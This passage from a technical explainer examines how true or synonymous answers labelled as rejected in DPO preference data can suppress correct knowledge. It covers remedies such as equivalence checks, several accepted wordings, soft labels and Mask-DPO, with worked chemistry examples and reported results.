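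To tell these cases apart, a designer can track the correct answer's probability on held-out questions during training, along with the total probability of all the listed options. Cho and colleagues found that a similar total, for the chosen and rejected responses together, fell steadily under DPO. If the total falls, the designer can then sample answers without showing the options and compare them with the answer key. If most are reworded correct answers, the displacement is benign. If they are new mistakes such as "oxygen", the model has become worse at answering the question, even if its multiple-choice score has improved.

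## When a rejected answer is true

Answers are often labeled as rejected only because they don't match the key, so a rejected answer can be true or partly true. This can happen in several ways, which cause different kinds of damage.

### Four cases

The table gives an example of each case. (The last two questions are invented.)

| Case | Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
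| Synonym of the key | Which substance is a compound? | table salt | sodium chloride |
| Second correct answer | The same question, with the options hidden | table salt | water |
| True, but not the best answer | Which phrase best describes table salt? | a compound of sodium and chlorine | a white solid |
| False answer with true statements in it | Is salt water a compound? | No. The salt and water are only mixed. | Salt water contains water and dissolved salt. The two have bonded chemically, so it is a compound. |

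"Table salt" and "sodium chloride" name the same substance, so knowledge of chemistry can't help the model choose between them. Training on this pair can only teach the model to prefer the answer key's wording. If the model also represents the two answers similarly, the training may cause likelihood displacement.

Rejecting "water" is probably worse for the model's knowledge. The two answers state different facts, and the easiest way for training to separate them may be to teach the model that water isn't a compound.

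When the rejected answer about table salt is "a white solid", the pair ranks the answers correctly. But the loss doesn't account for the worse answer also being true, so training keeps lowering its probability relative to the better answer. This does little harm if the model learns to give the most informative answer when a question asks for the best one. It does more harm if the model also stops describing table salt as a white solid in general.

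In the last row, the rejected answer as a whole is false, so the label is right. But DPO pushes down the probability of all the answer's tokens, including those in the true sentence about what salt water contains.

The answer key can also be wrong, in which case the chosen answer is false and the rejected one may be true. Chaduvula and colleagues looked for such pairs in chat data and swapped the chosen and rejected responses, as described earlier.

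### How often it happens

Guo and colleagues counted how often a language model produced synonyms of the correct answer when writing new distractors for 5,000 medical exam questions. Over 35,000 rounds of writing, 652 candidates meant the same as the correct answer. They included "vitamin B1" for thiamine, "temporal arteritis" for giant cell arteritis, and "anti-SSA antibodies" for anti-Ro antibodies. Only four matched the correct answer exactly, so a program that checked only for exact matches would have missed the other 648.

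The 652 candidates came from 222 questions, or 4.4% of the total. If they had been spread randomly across questions, they would have come from about 600. Some questions therefore yielded synonyms repeatedly, presumably because the correct answer has a well-known second name. Medicine has many such names, so the rate may be lower in other subjects.

These figures cover only the synonyms that an automatic check found, so they leave out any it missed, as well as second correct answers that aren't equivalent to the key. There is some indirect evidence that second correct answers are common once the options are hidden. In the check of MMLU-Pro described earlier, people reviewed the questions that had passed the filter and rejected more than a third because the questions were too vague or didn't have a single correct answer.

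True statements inside false answers are much more common. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an annotator model check each sentence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to 177 factual questions. It judged 49% of the sentences correct. Responses had about five sentences each, so a typical one contained two or three true sentences, and many rejected responses sampled from such a model would contain at least one.

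### Why harder distractors carry more risk

A generator that tries to write plausible distractors moves closer to the correct answer, and some of its attempts end up meaning the same thing. Selecting distractors that tempt the model then makes the problem worse. A model that knows some chemistry will pick true answers more often than false ones, so a true answer is more likely to survive the selection:

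$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{false})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 candidate wrong answers are actually true, and the designer keeps those that the model picks at least once in several attempts. If this keeps 80% of the true candidates and 20% of the false ones, 16 true and 196 false candidates remain, and the share that is true rises from 2% to 7.5%. A stronger model might pick 90% of the true candidates and only 5% of the false ones, which would leave 18 true and 49 false, so 27% of the "wrong" answers would be true. A designer should therefore be more suspicious of the wrong answers that a stronger model favours.

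Repeated selection can also preserve a mistake. Guo and colleagues' curation method ends by keeping the set of options on which the model does worst. If a synonym of the correct answer got past the check, the model would keep picking it. Those picks would count as errors, so the synonym would look like an excellent distractor and the method would tend to keep it.

### How suppression spreads to related answers

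Training on a pair changes the probabilities of answers outside it. In the notation of the previous section, a small DPO step changes the log-probability of another answer $z$ in proportion to

$$g_z\cdot g_w-g_z\cdot g_l,$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $z$. An answer that overlaps mostly with the rejected one becomes less likely. If "water" is the rejected answer and "table salt" the chosen one, we would expect "H₂O" to fall along with "water". If "sodium chloride" is the rejected answer, the effect on "NaCl" is harder to predict, because it overlaps with both answers in the pair.

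Kim, Bai and colleagues looked for such effects in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), using 64 prompts. For each prompt they had a chosen and a rejected response from GPT-4o, a third response written independently, and a copy of the chosen response that they edited by hand, using synonyms, paraphrases and different punctuation while keeping the meaning. They then took one DPO step on a single pair and measured how the probabilities of all four responses changed.

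The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the independent response hardly changed. The edited copy also became noticeably more likely, although it wasn't in the training data. Kim and colleagues' theorem predicts no change for a response absent from the data, because the theorem treats responses as separate. They attribute the difference to similarity in meaning.

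When Kim and colleagues instead took one training step on all the pairs together, many chosen responses became less likely. They suggest that updates for one pair interfere with similar responses in other pairs, an effect they call semantic spillover.

This shows that an increase in probability can spread to a reworded answer. A decrease could plausibly spread in the same way, but the experiment didn't include a reworded version of the rejected response. The edited copies also shared many words with the originals, so part of the increase may have come from that overlap. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" share no words, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly training on one would affect the other.

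Gu and colleagues found signs of a wider spread, across topics. They used the model's own embeddings (the vectors that represent each topic) to split their training questions into two groups, one with topics nearer to those in the test and one with topics farther away. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.4% after training on the nearer group and 68.9% after training on the farther one. Training on two random groups gave 70.6% and 71.1%. When they used other models' embeddings to split the questions, the gap between the nearer and farther groups was less than one point.

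So the effects of factual training seem to spread to facts that the model represents as related. A mistaken lesson about water could spread to other compounds in the same way, although Gu and colleagues measured only the spread of improvements.

### Rejecting valid rewordings

Even if every rejected answer is false, a model can learn to disfavor correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The chosen answer always uses the answer key's wording, so training rewards that wording along with the fact. The effect is stronger if synonyms of the correct answer sometimes appear among the rejected answers.

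One remedy is to include correct answers in several wordings. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested a similar idea on text encoders. They wanted an encoder to place a person's opinion close to statements the person would agree with, even when the wording differed. Each training example contained an opinion, a statement with the same view, and a statement with the opposite view.

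Ordinary encoders are poor at recognizing when two statements express the same view. One of the paper's examples is the opinion that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A copy edited to make the opposite point had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a reworded statement of the same view had only 0.82. On 875 comparisons of this kind, the encoder sentence-T5-XL scored the reworded statement as more similar 48.3% of the time, and another widely used encoder did so only 6.3% of the time.

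Blair and colleagues then varied the wording of the two statements separately while training sentence-T5-XL. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The "real votes" column shows how often the encoder correctly predicted which of two statements a participant in an online discussion would prefer, averaged over 11 datasets. The last column shows its accuracy on the 875 comparisons.

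| Statement with the same view | Statement with the opposite view | Real votes | Reworded against edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| reworded | close copy | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| close copy | close copy | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| reworded | different wording | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| close copy | different wording | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| no training | no training | 65.2 | 48.3 |

Most of the accuracy gain on the 875 comparisons came from the opposite statements that closely copied the opinion. Adding reworded statements of the same view raised accuracy by another point there and by 1.7 points on real votes. Using both kinds of statement gave the best result on both tests, which supports pairing near-miss rejected answers with varied correct ones.

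These results make over-rejection look less worrying. With close copies on both sides, the encoder never saw a thoroughly reworded statement of the same view, yet its accuracy on the reworded comparisons rose from 48.3% to 78.9%. Perhaps seeing two close copies forced it to learn which small edits change the meaning. But these encoders learned to compare opinions, so DPO on facts could behave differently.

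Over-rejection in a language model is easy to test for. The designer writes a second correct wording of the answer for some held-out questions and measures the probability of both wordings before and after training. If the answer key's wording becomes more probable while the second falls far below its starting probability, the model has probably learned to prefer a particular wording.

### Checking distractors for equivalence

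The most direct protection is to compare each distractor with the correct answer and discard it if the two mean the same thing. Guo and colleagues used a language model to make this comparison and replaced the discarded distractors.

Measuring similarity with an ordinary encoder would take fewer resources, but the results above suggest that it could wrongly discard a useful near-miss that copies most of the correct answer and keep a synonym that shares no words with it. An encoder trained to recognise answers that state the same fact, like the one by Hoche and colleagues, should do better.

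Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" are interchangeable when the question asks for a compound, but not when it asks for the everyday name of sodium chloride. The check therefore has to include the question as well as the two answers.

Comparing a candidate with the key can't catch a second correct answer, because two correct answers, such as "water" and "table salt", can mean different things. The designer has to check whether the candidate itself correctly answers the question. This is harder and requires knowledge of the subject, and a judge model may share the misconceptions of the model in training. A check that is too strict will also wrongly discard near-misses that look true but are false.

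### Accepting several wordings

A designer who knows a synonym for the correct answer can use it as a chosen answer instead of just removing it from the rejected ones. In the earlier one-symbol example, "table salt" started with a probability of 0.40, "salt water" with 0.35 and "sodium chloride" with 0.10. Rejecting "salt water" in favour of "table salt" lowered the probability of "sodium chloride" to 0.07.

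Now suppose training splits the increase equally between the two correct wordings, raising each logit by 0.5 while still lowering that of "salt water" by 1. The probability of "sodium chloride" rises to 0.15 and that of "table salt" to 0.60, while that of "salt water" falls to 0.12. Training on the key's wording alone would have reduced "salt water" only slightly further, to 0.09.

This protects only the wordings that somebody lists. A model can generate more, but it may introduce errors, and a false paraphrase among the chosen answers could be worse than a missing one. Listing wordings also doesn't help much with open questions such as the one about compounds, which has more correct answers than anyone could list.

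### Soft labels

A soft label tells the loss that the rejected answer may deserve to win. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the label is wrong, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin. Differentiating shows that the weight on the pair changes from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. Training now has a stopping point, because the weight reaches zero when the margin is $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$.

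Softening every label by the same small $\varepsilon$ does little to protect a rejected answer that is true. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the starting weight is 0.45 instead of 0.50, and training stops at a margin of 2.9. By that point, at $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about six-trillion-fold. The true answer would have almost no probability left long before the soft label stopped the training.

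Soft labels work better when the doubtful pairs have larger values of $\varepsilon$. A pair of synonyms should have $\varepsilon=0.5$, which gives it no weight at the start of training. But a designer who can recognise a synonym could drop the pair, so the method is most useful where a judge is unsure. It may also suit rejected answers that are true but not the best, where a moderate preference is appropriate.

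Some errors may be tolerable without correction. Blair and colleagues swapped the two statements in a random share of their training examples. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on real votes only from 68.6% to 68.5%, and accuracy on the reworded comparisons from 80.0% to 77.1%. Swapping 30% lowered accuracy on the reworded comparisons to 64.1%, and swapping half left the encoder about as accurate as before training.

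Synonyms among the rejected answers in 4% of questions might do little harm to a model's average score, because a synonym is a less serious error than a swapped example. But the swapped examples were random, whereas false negatives are concentrated among answers that the model favours and questions whose answers have several names. The model could stop giving many of those answers while its average score stays high.

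### Discarding the hardest candidates

A cruder remedy is to discard the rejected answers that the model favours most, such as any it gives a higher probability than the key. These are the most likely to be true, by the calculation above. This method requires no judge and can remove second correct answers as well as synonyms.

However, this rule also removes the model's most serious mistakes from the rejected answers. In the earlier example about Australia, it would discard Sydney, the most useful answer to reject. The model's probabilities can't distinguish a misconception from a correct answer that the key omits.

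It would be better to use the rule to decide which candidates a person should check. These are usually far fewer than the distractors, and an expert can often tell in a few seconds whether a candidate is true.

### Sparing the true sentences

When the rejected answer is a long explanation, discarding it for one true sentence would leave few pairs. Mask-DPO, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, keeps the pair but ignores the parts that would teach the wrong lesson:

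1. Sample several responses to each question from the model in training.
2. Have an annotator model label each sentence as correct or incorrect.
3. Choose the response with the highest share of correct sentences and reject the one with the lowest.
4. Run DPO using only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

Write $\delta_i$ for the log-ratio of sentence $i$ between the model in training and the reference model, given the question and the sentences before it. In ordinary DPO, an answer's log-ratio is the sum of $\delta_i$ over all its sentences. Mask-DPO drops some of the terms:

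$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\in T_w}\delta_i-\beta\sum_{j\in F_l}\delta_j\Big)\Big],$$

where $T_w$ contains the true sentences of the chosen response and $F_l$ the false sentences of the rejected one. In the salt water example, the loss no longer pushes down "Salt water contains water and dissolved salt." It still lowers the probability of continuing with the false claim about bonding.

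Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 on other topics. They scored the responses with the annotator that had labelled the training data and with FactScore, a separate method that counts correct and incorrect facts.

| Training | Correct sentences, by the annotator | Correct facts, by FactScore | Correct facts per response | Incorrect facts per response |
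|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2% | 19.4% | 5.95 | 21.29 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | 5.71 | 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 5.90 | 18.59 |

The mask added 9.1 points according to the annotator but only 2.1 according to FactScore. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because the model may have learned to satisfy the annotator. As the method predicts, ordinary DPO slightly reduced the number of correct facts per response, and the mask prevented most of that loss.

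The results were less reassuring on biographies, a task that the training data didn't include. Mask-DPO raised the FactScore result from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per response fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The percentage improved because incorrect facts fell further, from 31.6 to 15.2. So the model became more accurate partly by stating less, and ignoring true sentences in the rejected responses didn't prevent it from leaving out true facts. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with FactTune, the earlier method, which uses DPO without a mask. That version scored 38.0%, with 15.9 correct and 24.0 incorrect facts per response. But FactTune's preference pairs were based on FactScore instead of the annotator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

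The source of the responses mattered even more than the mask. When a different model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both responses in each pair, the annotator's score was only 59.4%. In another run, Llama wrote the chosen responses with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it. The chosen responses should have been more accurate, yet the trained model scored 39.4%, lower than before training. It also wrote about three times as many sentences as the normal Mask-DPO model. It may have learned to imitate the detail of the chosen responses without the document to supply the facts.

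The mask depends on the annotator, so if the annotator marks a true sentence as false, training still pushes its probability down in full. The mask also works on whole sentences, so it can't separate the true and false parts of "Salt water, which contains dissolved salt, is a compound." It doesn't help when the rejected answer is "sodium chloride" or "water", because an answer that short is either entirely kept or entirely masked. For one-phrase exam answers, the designer still has to find out which rejected answers are true.
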